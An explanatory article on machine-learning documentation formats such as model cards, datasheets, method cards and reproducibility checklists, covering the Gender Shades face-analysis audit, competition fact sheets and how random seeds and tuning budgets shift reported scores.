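# Algorithm fact sheets and model cards: documenting what a machine-learning method is, how it was trained and how it was evaluated

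## Why machine-learning results need standard documents

Machine-learning researchers and companies increasingly publish documents in a fixed format that describe what a method, dataset, trained model or service is and how its makers built and tested it. The best-known format is the model card, a short document about one trained model. Most of the formats go back to a handful of proposals from 2018. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for the papers that introduced model cards and datasheets (the equivalent for datasets). Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing open models, has adopted the model card.

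### The parts of a machine-learning result

Machine learning produces software by deriving rules from examples, rather than having a programmer write them. For example, a company that wants a program to label photographs of faces as female or male gathers photographs that already have the right labels, called the training data. The algorithm, or method, is the procedure that turns this data into a working program. It includes how the images are prepared, how the neural network is designed and how the network's internal numbers are corrected after each error. The trained model is the final set of numbers.

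Hyperparameters are settings chosen by the developer rather than learned in training, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the model's numbers) or the number of passes through the data. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In the training runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models, only the model's starting values and the order of the data were random. Changing either one alone made the finished models vary almost as much as changing both.

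To find out how well the model works, the developer runs it on test data, examples that played no part in training, and computes a metric, for instance the share of faces that get the wrong label. In symbols:

model = A(D, h, s)

result = m(model, test set)

A published score depends on the algorithm, the training data, the hyperparameters, the random seed, the metric and the test set. Each document format covers only some of these.

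| Part | Format that describes it |
|---|---|
| A, the algorithm | Algorithm fact sheet, method card |
| D, the training data | Datasheet, data statement, dataset nutrition label |
| h and s, the settings and seed of one training run | No format of their own; model cards and FactSheets have room for some of this |
| The trained model and its results | Model card |
| m and the test set | Eval factsheet |
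| A whole service, perhaps with several models inside | FactSheet |
| A general-purpose model with its capability and safety tests | System card |

Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta proposed a later document, the eval factsheet, in *Eval Factsheets* (2025). They did so because a model card gives scores without a structured account of how the testers arrived at them, such as who or what judged the answers and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

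The equation is a simplification. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracing where a model came from, counts the software library used in training as a separate ingredient, whereas the equation includes it in A. A language model's result also depends on the prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question, so *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) adapts the model card to document prompts.

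### What a bare score leaves open

If one paper reports 84% on a test and another reports 81%, the second method may be worse, but the first team may also have had better data, tried more hyperparameter settings or had a lucky random seed. Readers can't tell from the scores alone what caused the difference.

Changing only the random seed can change a model's score noticeably. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a language model repeatedly with the same data, settings and number of steps, varying only the seed. Their 1,000-question test had a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, because a different 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different score. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The team had previously compared training recipes using one run of each, and concluded that it had been reporting "differences finer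 than our ruler could resolve".

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes the same problem on standard language-understanding tasks. Across five seeds, accuracy on COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The researchers also examined the folk belief that seed 42 does better than others, and found no seed that was consistently best across tasks.

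When a model picks its words partly at random, its test score also depends on the random seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points for nine models, each run 20 times on mathematics tests without retraining. The variation was especially large on AIME'24, a 30-question competition exam, where one more right answer raises the score by about three points. Averaging over many runs is an easy remedy, but readers can't know that a developer did this unless the developer documents it.

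Hyperparameters may matter more than seeds. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compares their effects on how much private text models leak when trained on the same collection of company emails. Changing the hyperparameters moved the leakage score about twice as much as changing the seed, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.28 for the larger model at one level of privacy protection. The two effects were equal for the smaller model under the strictest protection, and the score does not measure accuracy.

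So a description of the dataset, however good, cannot stand in for the rest. Two models can share a datasheet and behave differently. Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency*, work through a case in which engineers build an image detector in the usual way. They start from a network that others trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, shrink their own pictures to 640 by 480 pixels and reuse the original training script. Four things can then go wrong:

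- The resizing function in popular software libraries has a subtle flaw that distorts images.
- The chosen image size can skew the patterns that the network learns.
- The default padding, a border of zeros around the image, can leave blind spots for small objects.
- ImageNet's categories can conflict with the objects that the engineers want to find.

Engineers can avoid all four if they know about them. A datasheet for the team's own pictures would mention none.

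Balanced training data do not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a study in which the Pew Research Center trained several gender-identification models on equal numbers of images of women and men. Every model was still at least somewhat more accurate on one gender than on the other.

### The face-analysis failures

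Readers also cannot tell from a score alone whether it will hold for other people or in other places. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cite the same case. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) later tested three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces by gender.

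They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The error rates, in percent, were:

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
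|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of nearly 94%, but a customer whose users were mostly darker-skinned women would have seen errors on about one face in five. The portraits were an easy test because the poses were steady and the faces neutral or smiling, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected worse results on everyday photographs. They also considered whether lower-quality pictures from the African parliaments explained the gap. The South African portraits matched the European ones in resolution and covered the widest range of skin types, and the pattern was much the same on those alone.

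Customers could not find this out from the vendors. The documentation of the three products described the methods only loosely, left out the training data and gave no scores on existing benchmarks. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

The audit also did not establish why the errors were so uneven. Most people in the public benchmarks of the time had lighter skin (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), which made skewed training data an obvious possible cause, but the vendors had not disclosed what they trained on. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested whether hair influenced the outcome, because most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. In terms of the equation, outsiders had a result and had to guess at A, D and h.

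After the breakdown was published, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This is good evidence that publishing results by group can lead vendors to improve their products. It is weaker evidence that documents written by vendors would have the same effect, because here outsiders did the testing and named the companies. Differences also persisted in related products, for which *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports error rates of 9.7% for darker and 8.5% for lighter skin.

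### Models from other industries

The people who proposed the new formats took them from trades that had faced a similar problem. Datasheets come from electronics, where every component ships with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues give the example of capacitors, which all share one idealised mathematical model. Real capacitors depart from that model in small ways that are harmless in one circuit and damaging in another, so a buyer needs to know how a given capacitor behaves. Electronics also has international standards, the work of close to 20,000 experts, that specify the tests behind a datasheet. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2018 that machine learning had no standard tests of that kind.

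*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) is modeled on food labels. A 1990 US law required a uniform "Nutrition Facts" panel on many foods. In later surveys, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food, and five years after the law about a third said they had stopped buying some product because of what they read there. Consumers also found the comparison with a "Daily Value" confusing and could have used more information about where that benchmark came from. Printing a machine-learning score next to a reference value may confuse readers in the same way if the source of the reference value isn't explained.

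*FactSheets*, a 2018 paper by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, draws on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests itself and the declaration is often voluntary, whereas certification requires an outside tester. In the United States, a manufacturer can declare many consumer products safe without outside testing, but an accepted laboratory must test children's products. Arnold and colleagues wanted AI services to begin with voluntary declarations, and expected outside certification to follow, if at all, mainly where the stakes were highest.

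Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group, comes from medicine. After drug trials with only male participants led to overdosing in women, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues also cite car safety, where testers began using crash-test dummies with typically female proportions only after research showed that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

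### The proposals of 2018 and 2019

Gebru and colleagues posted the first draft of their datasheet proposal on 23 March 2018. The nutrition label followed in May, IBM's FactSheets in August and model cards in October. Model cards were presented at a conference in January 2019. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a format for language datasets. The Partnership on AI, whose members come from companies, universities and civil society, set out to merge these templates. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) described the project that December. It reported that the existing templates ran from one page to more than ten, that there was no consensus on which practices worked best, and that nobody had recorded what the people affected by these systems would want to read. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* later collected the questions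 from all five formats in one appendix.

### The author's candour

The developer who fills in a model card usually wants people to use the model. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard could be strict enough to prevent deliberate or accidental misleading presentation, and they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

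Gebru and colleagues likewise did not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. When they tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in a separate section. The researchers removed that section and spread its questions among the others. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking directly about regulatory compliance and asked for relevant facts instead.

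Arnold and colleagues at IBM warned that a supplier may choose test conditions that make its service look good. They argued for fixed metrics and test procedures, although their own template accepts "Proprietary" as a valid answer.

Unlike free-form documentation, a fixed list of questions makes gaps visible. In 2017 the three face-analysis vendors could omit error rates by skin type without appearing to omit anything, because customers had no reason to expect such figures. An empty "results by group" field would have given a careful buyer a reason to ask about them, though the form would not have stopped a vendor from entering false figures. Raji and Yang also argue that writing documentation makes developers think about risks at each step, whoever reads the result, but they do not measure this effect.

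## Describing the method: algorithm fact sheets, method cards and reproducibility checklists

A model card describes one trained model, so the settings and faults listed in it belong to that model. Engineers who want to train a new model on their own data need to know what holds for the method in general. A document about a method should therefore contain:

- its purpose, and the tasks for which it is unsuitable
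- its assumptions, for example that a rectangle can enclose every object it has to find
- its hyperparameters, the values worth trying and the known effect of each
- its common failures, with causes and remedies
- the time, memory and hardware that training takes
- the tuning procedure: how to search for good hyperparameter values, and how many to try

Zero padding, which can hide small objects from an image detector, shows how model cards and method cards differ. A model card might state that a model uses zero padding. Adkins and colleagues, who proposed the method card, advise engineers to mirror the edge of the image instead, which also helps with models that nobody has trained yet.

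### Fact sheets in machine-learning competitions

Competition organisers were collecting descriptions of methods long before anyone proposed a method card. In a typical contest, all entrants work on the same task and data, and a leaderboard ranks their scores but doesn't show why one entry beat another. After a 2003 contest on feature selection (choosing the useful input variables), the organisers surveyed leading teams about their methods. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues report in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that 12 of the 19 teams in the survey used kernel methods, a family of algorithms that compare examples with one another. Several teams had used the same algorithm but got clearly different results. The organisers suspected that the choice of hyperparameters was responsible, and began preparing a new benchmark on hyperparameter selection.

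The organisers could also check some of what entrants told them. The scoring favoured entries that needed few input variables, so a team could gain by declaring fewer than it had used. The organisers warned entrants that they would verify the declarations, ran several checks and found no entry that looked fraudulent. Someone who reads a vendor's document usually cannot check its claims this way.

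ChaLearn, a Californian non-profit that has run competitions since 2005, made the fact sheet a regular part of them. In *ChaLearn HEP competitions*, its president, Isabelle Guyon, divides running a contest into five steps: define, implement, attract, reward and harvest. Fact sheets belong to the last step, along with the winners' open-source code and workshops. In August 2016, the organisers of a ChaLearn contest on recognising gestures in video asked each team for its code, instructions for running it and a fact sheet (gesture_challenge, 2016). Teams filled in the required sections of a short template, plus any optional ones that suited their method, and returned it as a PDF.

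Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, suggest that organisers ask entrants about their techniques and tools, their computing resources (especially for training) and the time they spent. Most of their other questions are about the entrants and the contest, such as where people came from, what they already knew, how they heard about it, which tutorials helped and whether the platform was easy to use. They recommend a form that is anonymous by default and mixes multiple-choice questions, which are easier to analyse, with free text. They also advise organisers to announce it in the last days of the contest, before people move on. Their list has no questions about a method's assumptions or typical failures, which an engineer would need to know to reuse the method.

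A much longer form comes from biomedical image analysis. Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the winner the best?*, studied all 80 competitions held at two conferences in 2021. Their form had up to 168 questions, of which each entrant saw only the relevant ones, in five parts:

1. the team and its task
2. expertise and working environment
3. strategy for the contest
4. characteristics of the algorithm
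5. miscellaneous information

The published answers on infrastructure and strategy cover hardware, training time, working hours, lines of code and how the team made its design decisions. The answers on the algorithm cover outside data, augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), handling of images too large for memory, the loss function that training minimises, internal testing, post-processing and the number of models in the final entry. Entrants answered before they knew their final rank, so that it would not influence their answers.

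### What organisers learned from the answers

The ChaLearn AutoML challenge came closer than most contests to ranking methods rather than trained models. In its blind rounds, entrants submitted code that had to train and tune a model on unfamiliar data within 20 minutes, with no human help. Guyon, Chaabane and colleagues (2016), in *A brief Review of the ChaLearn AutoML Challenge*, pooled the answers of 28 teams:

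| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data | About half used standard steps such as rescaling and filling in missing values; more than two thirds reduced the number of variables |
| Type of model | 75% used decision trees, alone or with other methods; almost half used linear methods |
| Choosing between models | About two thirds used cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-back training data; the rest relied on the leaderboard |
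| Combining models | 82% combined several models |
| Software | 82% used Python; about 90% made their code open source |
| Memory | More than half used 8 to 32 GB; 18% used more |
| How computing time grows with the data | Most could not give a reliable answer |

Some of these figures reflect the contest more than the methods. The organisers had supplied sample code in Python, which helps explain why so many teams used that language. The time limit also suited decision trees, because each tree trains quickly and adding more improves the result. But the popularity of trees fits earlier experience. In a 2009 contest, more than 450 participants predicted which customers of the telecom company Orange would switch provider or buy more. Guyon, Lemaire and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the KDD Cup 2009*, concluded that ensembles of decision trees work well for large tables with mixed types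 of variables and many missing values. A method document needs statements like this about which data a method suits.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because most of the people who built these methods could not say how training time grows with the amount of data. An engineer with ten times as much data would want to know whether training takes ten times as long or a hundred times. In the part of the contest where entrants could keep their code private, a team from Intel did as well as the overall winner, a team from Freiburg. The organisers thought Intel's software was probably much faster but had no way to compare their speeds.

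Survey results also depend on who answers. Organisers of an energy prediction contest surveyed the leading teams, and 90% of the data came from the top 5%, according to *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (2022). Such answers show what good teams do, but not whether weaker teams did the same. After HiggsML, a contest on detecting particles, 35 teams answered a survey, mostly in free text. The contest's forum held 1,401 posts, but *Data Science as a New Frontier for Design* (2015) reports that most participants' views on any given topic were missing. Eisenmann and colleagues had a better response rate, with a median of 72% where they knew how many people had taken part.

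### How the tuning budget changes a score

After each blind round of the AutoML challenge, entrants had more than a month to improve their methods by hand, using the same data and their own computers. The winners' average scores rose by 15 to 35% in three of the four rounds where this comparison was possible. In the fourth, the rise was far larger because almost every blind entry had failed. Entrants could change more than hyperparameters, so these figures include the effects of other improvements as well as tuning.

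A simple example isolates the effect of tuning. Suppose that a developer picks hyperparameter settings at random, and that each try gives an accuracy of 70, 75 or 80% with equal chance. One try scores 75% on average. A developer who makes several tries and reports only the best will usually score higher. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the expected best score of *n* tries:

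E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here V is the score of one random try, and the sum runs over every possible score v. The bracketed term is the probability that the best score is exactly v, which happens when all *n* tries score v or less but not all score less than v.

With five tries, the chance that the best score is 80 is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 211/243. The chance that it is 75 is 31/243, and the chance that all five tries score 70 is 1/243. The expected best score is therefore

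(211 × 80 + 31 × 75 + 1 × 70) / 243 ≈ 79.3%

The method is unchanged, but its reported score has risen by more than four points. The table adds a rival method that is one point better at every setting.

| Tries | Method | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| 10 | 79.9 | 80.9 |

If the better method's developers try only two settings and the worse method's developers try five, the worse method appears to be about a point better. A reader can correct for this only if both teams report how many settings they tried.

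Even when two methods get the same number of tries, which one ranks higher sometimes depends on that number. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network at sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten tries, and the neural network did better after that.

The formula assumes that each try is an independent random draw, but real tuning often doesn't work that way. The entrants whom Eisenmann and colleagues surveyed attributed a median of 60% of their decisions to human judgement, such as setting a value from experience, and 40% to empirical methods such as automated search. An expert's first guess may be as good as the best of many random ones, so a count of tries can understate the effort behind it. The budget can also be reported as computing time. Entrants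 estimated a median of 267 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for all the models they trained during development, including failures, and 24 for the final submission, so a fact sheet that gave only the final run would leave out most of the computing time.

Entrants who make many attempts can also score well by luck. In HiggsML, one entrant used a script to resubmit with slightly altered settings five times a day, the platform's limit. According to Marot and colleagues, this put the entrant first on the public leaderboard but only seventh on the hidden data that decided the contest. The organisers learned of the script from the entrant's blog, which they found by searching the web. *Analysis of the IJCNN 2011 UTL challenge* (Guyon, Dror and colleagues, 2012) reports that one team likewise came first on the practice data and fourth on the final data. Such cases were not typical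 of that contest. Scores on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.88 once the analysts removed a few outliers, and most entrants did well by choosing settings on the practice data.

### The method card

Adkins and colleagues designed their card for engineers who build models and for outside reviewers. It covers methods that can produce a complete model with a defined input, output and task. They use the term "components" for smaller parts, such as a padding rule, which appear as entries within a card. A system that includes several models or human reviewers needs a document like IBM's FactSheet instead.

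The template has seven sections. Its accompanying example describes how to detect traffic lights with a single-shot detector, a network that finds objects in one pass over an image.

*Basic method information* covers the method's name, purpose, publications and reference code, with an example of input and output. The traffic-light method takes a picture from a single street camera and returns a box around each light, with its colour and a confidence score. It is meant for offline analysis, such as searching a collection of street scenes.

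*Safety and troubleshooting* covers unsuitable uses, known weaknesses and common failures. The example rules out autonomous driving and advises against night scenes. The detector is likely to miss red lights close to vehicles because they look like tail lights. Engineers can generate more training images of such scenes, or find the cars first and mask them. They can also look for faults inside the network by feeding it an empty image and checking whether anything still activates.

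*Data preparation* includes sampling, batching and splitting the data into training and test sets. Cameras record street scenes at fixed intervals, so a wait at a red light produces many nearly identical pictures. The curators suggest sampling by similarity to avoid these near-duplicates. Yellow lights are rare in the available data and often look large, since most of the pictures were taken close to a junction. Engineers should therefore add more pictures of yellow lights and make sure that the validation data contain enough of them.

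*Modelling and optimization* lists the hyperparameters, with suitable values and known effects. The example gives a strength of 0.00004 for one common safeguard against overfitting and advises against using another, dropout, in part of the network. It also advises against compressing the model, because that could obscure the features of small objects.

*Method benchmarking* recommends that engineers measure success by average precision, a standard score for object detectors, calculated overall and separately for each colour and object size. It suggests having people double-check the results if engineers lower the detection threshold to catch more lights. With a small base network, the method trains within hours and analyses an image in 38 milliseconds on a single-core machine.

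*Interpretability and explainability* lists tools that show which parts of a picture led to a detection and which training images influenced it. *Robustness* covers unfamiliar conditions. The detector will probably do worse in cities missing from the training data, and engineers need to refresh the data regularly because cities keep updating their lights.

The example is useful, but an engineer would notice flaws in it. Under data preparation, the curators say not to resize the image, which measures 1280 by 840 pixels. Under modelling, they say to resize each side to *a* × 2^*d* + 1, where *d* is the number of pooling layers (layers that shrink the image) and *a* is a scaling factor. With three pooling layers, 1281 by 841 fits the formula, so adding one row and one column of pixels might satisfy both instructions, but the engineer has to work that out. The example also leaves some of the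 template's prompts unanswered, including those on learning rates and adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model).

The template covers hyperparameters and their effects, which helps someone tune a new model, but it has no prompt for the number of settings the developers tried. A reader therefore could not use a completed card to correct a published score for its tuning budget.

Adkins and colleagues suggest that teams update their cards as they learn more, and use them to train new colleagues. Related methods can share a general card, so that advice on image sizes, for example, is written only once for a whole family of networks. Parts of a card could also be used to generate starting code. The proposal came out of preliminary interviews with engineers, who often struggled to make informed design choices and to improve the accuracy of existing models. Adkins and colleagues do not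 test whether engineers with a method card build better models.

### Description and prescription

Adkins and colleagues call model cards, datasheets and FactSheets mainly descriptive, because they record the properties of something that exists. A prescriptive document gives instructions for making something new or fixing it when it goes wrong. They compare model cards and FactSheets to the manual that comes with a car, and their own method card to a repair manual. The method card contains both descriptions, such as "the detector finds only rectangular areas", and prescriptions, such as "mask the cars first".

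Asking a winning team is enough to learn which techniques it used, but recommending a technique requires evidence that it helped. Modern methods have so many interdependent parts that observers can easily credit the wrong one. Eisenmann and colleagues designed their study around this problem. They related entrants' answers to the final rankings with a statistical model that allowed for differences between contests, then asked the winners which choices had mattered.

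All the winning solutions used augmentation, but so did 85% of the entrants in the general survey, so augmentation alone can't explain much of the difference. The gap was somewhat larger for post-processing, which 66% of winners and 48% of entrants used. Two broader habits stood out among highly ranked teams: they designed their method around the contest's metric, and they studied the cases where the method failed. These findings are more useful to an engineer than a list of popular techniques, but they are still correlations. The typical leader of a winning team had a doctorate and five years of experience in the field, which may also help explain the team's success.

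### Explainability fact sheets and care labels

Two other formats describe methods for narrower purposes. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, deal with methods that explain a model's predictions, for example by highlighting the words that led a program to classify an email as spam. Their sheet has five parts:

- functional: which models and data the method works with, its assumptions and its computing cost
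- operational: what form the explanation takes, and who it is for
- usability: for instance, whether the explanation is faithful to the model and short enough to follow
- safety: whether it leaks private information or helps someone to game the model
- validation: which user studies or artificial tests support it

Sokol and Flach drew these criteria from a survey of the research literature. They wanted readers to be able to compare a method's theoretical properties with those of the software that implements it. The two can differ; for example, a method may work with any kind of model in principle, while the available program accepts only tables of numbers.

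*Yes We Care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) proposes care labels, modelled on the ones in clothes, for people who want to use machine learning as they use a washing machine, without studying how it works. Each label combines what theory guarantees about a method with the results of tests on a particular implementation. The paper applies the labels to Markov random fields, which are statistical models of how variables depend on each other. One algorithm for these models gives exact answers but can take exponentially longer as the connections between variables become more complex. Another is usually faster but approximate, and may never settle on an answer. A user who sees only an accuracy score would miss this trade-off.

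The label takes more work than a form that developers fill in themselves, because someone has to translate the theory into tests and run them, but users don't have to rely on the developer's claims. It works best for methods with firm theoretical guarantees, and large neural networks have few of these.

### The NeurIPS reproducibility checklist

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have to complete a checklist about it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference introduced such a checklist in 2019. The items on the method were a clear description, the assumptions and an analysis of how much time, memory and data the algorithm needs. The items on the experiments were the range of hyperparameters, how researchers chose the best ones, the number of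 runs, the variation between results and the computing equipment. Unlike the method card template, the checklist thus covered the tuning procedure.

Authors gave optimistic answers. They said that they had described their method clearly in 97% of submissions, and that they had reported their hyperparameters and how they chose them in 89%. But for 36% of submissions, they considered error bars, which show how much a result varies, not applicable. That share is hard to justify because a random seed can change a score so much. About a third of the reviewers found the answers useful when they judged a paper.

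The clearest change was that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from fewer than half in 2018. In 2019 the conference also adopted a policy encouraging authors to submit code and ran a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. There was no comparison group, so the checklist's share of the increase is unknown. Code is also only part of a method's description, since even working code may not show how many settings its authors tried.

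The checklist has since expanded to sixteen questions in the 2025 edition, which also cover limitations, effects on society, licences, research on human subjects and the use of language models. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. "No" is acceptable with a good reason, but the conference rejects papers that lack the checklist. Under the conference's guidelines, authors should also disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because some attempts failed. This would reveal the kind of gap that Eisenmann and colleagues found between 267 and 24 GPU hours.

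### Obstacles to documenting methods

Model cards have a natural place beside the models on Hugging Face. Adkins and colleagues hoped that others would add their prompts to Papers With Code, a community website that catalogued methods, with a short description of each and a list of the papers that used it. Meta closed the site in July 2025.

They considered the effort of writing a major obstacle because engineers may not see the benefit. They kept the entries in their example short for that reason, and suggested giving outside reviewers bullet points and new team members the details. Model cards also take time to write, so effort cannot fully explain why they have spread further.

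Competition organisers can put some pressure on authors by requiring contestants to hand over their code before they collect a prize, but Marot and colleagues note that contestants who don't win prizes often don't hand over theirs. Even willing authors may not have the answers. Most of the AutoML teams, for example, could not say how their methods would cope with more data.

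## Describing the training data and the model's ancestry

Two teams can follow the same method card and end up with very different models because they train on different data. Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet to describe those data. Their January 2020 version has more than 50 questions in seven groups, ordered by stage from planning to maintenance. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting data, while the plan is still easy to change, and then answer each group when they reach that stage.

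### The seven groups of questions

To try out their questions, Gebru and colleagues wrote datasheets for two well-known datasets. One, Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007), is a collection of news photographs for testing face recognition. The other is a set of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee at Cornell University first published in 2002 for research on whether software can tell praise from criticism.

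| Group | One of its questions | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" | Faces: to study recognition when nobody controls the pose, the lighting or who is in the picture |
| Composition | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | Faces: a few wrongly matched pairs and other labelling errors; wrong captions may have caused more |
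| Collection | "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" | Reviews: unknown |
| Preprocessing | "Is the software used to preprocess/clean/label the instances available?" | Reviews: no |
| Uses | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | Faces: high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | "Does the dataset have a digital object identifier (DOI)?" | Reviews: no, and there is no backup archive |
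| Maintenance | "Is there an erratum?" | Reviews: not as such, but notes with the later versions list known errors |

Another question about composition is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and how large each one is. The makers of the face dataset had not recorded this, but researchers later had three crowd workers label each picture. By those labels, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White and 1.57% were 20 or younger. A company that wanted to recognise pupils at a school gate could see from the age figure that it needed other data.

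According to the preprocessing answers, Pang and Lee labeled each review by its star rating. On a five-star scale, they counted four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative, and discarded everything in between. A model trained on these reviews therefore gets no lukewarm examples, and its score on the dataset's own test reviews doesn't measure how well it classifies them.

Some of the answers are weak. One question under "uses" is whether anything about the dataset's composition could lead to unfair treatment or other harm. For the faces, the answer is that the risk is minimal because the pictures were already public. That doesn't address the shortage of women and young people noted elsewhere in the same datasheet. The datasheet gives the same reason for not asking the people in the pictures for consent.

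Gebru and colleagues had not made either dataset. They chose these two largely because the creators had documented them unusually well, but still had to answer "unknown" to several questions, including whether anyone had carried out an ethical review. Creators can easily record such facts during collection, but recovering them years later is hard.

### Written and automatic answers

After their trials with product teams, Gebru and colleagues also reworded their questions to discourage yes/no answers. Many still begin with "is", "was" or "does", but a request for a description follows. The request usually applies only if the answer is yes, so a creator can still answer just "no", as in the film-review datasheet's entry on restrictions imposed by third parties.

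"Datasheets for Datasets" argues against automating datasheets. Software could fill in much of one, but the questions are meant to make dataset creators reflect on what they are doing and change their plans if an answer troubles them.

Writing a datasheet by hand can introduce errors. The face datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in its text but 5,649 in a table, a mistake that a program counting the names would not have made. The first figure must be right, because 1,680 people have two or more pictures and 4,069 have one.

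The dataset nutrition label relies more on software. Holland and colleagues divided it into seven modules, of which only the first is compulsory:

- metadata, such as file format, size, licence and share of missing values
- provenance: the source, the authors and the version history
- a description of each variable
- simple statistics
- charts of how pairs of variables relate
- artificial data from a statistical model of the dataset
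- correlations with outside data, such as a census

People write the first three, and software ideally produces the statistics and charts. The label suits tables of numbers better than photographs or text, and the prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, describe a format that they developed at Google over two years, during which they helped 12 teams to write 22 cards. Their template covers 31 themes and breaks each one into questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, the levels are:

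- telescope: does the dataset contain any, such as race or age?
- periscope: for each one, did the team collect it on purpose, or can others merely infer it?
- microscope: why did the team include it, and how might that affect the use of the data?

Periscope questions often call for counts and summaries, which software can produce more accurately than people. Microscope questions, which concern reasons and assumptions, were the hardest for teams to answer and are difficult to automate, but they helped teams and their readers assess risks. The objection to automation is much stronger for microscope questions than for a count of photographs.

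In one of their case studies, a data card prompted people to reflect on a dataset, although the team had already finished it. The team had labelled the apparent age and gender of people in 30,000 images, and the card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, and began to question when a labeller should choose "unknown". Software could also have calculated the percentage, but the discussion began because people read it.

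Writing a card by hand does not guarantee reflection either. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams tended to copy a finished card from a similar dataset and edit it. This saved time but left identical, inaccurate answers in several cards, and any error in the original spread to the copies. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, while readers wanted to know whether a missing answer was unknown or withheld by the company.

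### Data statements and borrowed data

Bender and Friedman designed data statements for collections of speech and writing, where it matters who is speaking. They cite surveys of two language-technology conferences in which 33 to 81% of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

A data statement identifies the language variety precisely, for instance English as spoken in Palo Alto. It also gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers and of the annotators who labelled their words, because annotators' backgrounds affect how they understand a text. A separate section describes the speech situation, since people talk differently to friends, strangers and machines.

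Such details help readers predict where a system will fail. Bender and Friedman describe a program that judged the sentiment of reviews and rated Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings. It had learned word associations from a large body of text in which "Mexican" often appeared near negative words.

A full data statement accompanies the dataset, and every paper that uses the dataset should include a summary of the statement in 60 to 100 words. If researchers assemble a dataset from older ones, they should include the older data statements in a provenance appendix.

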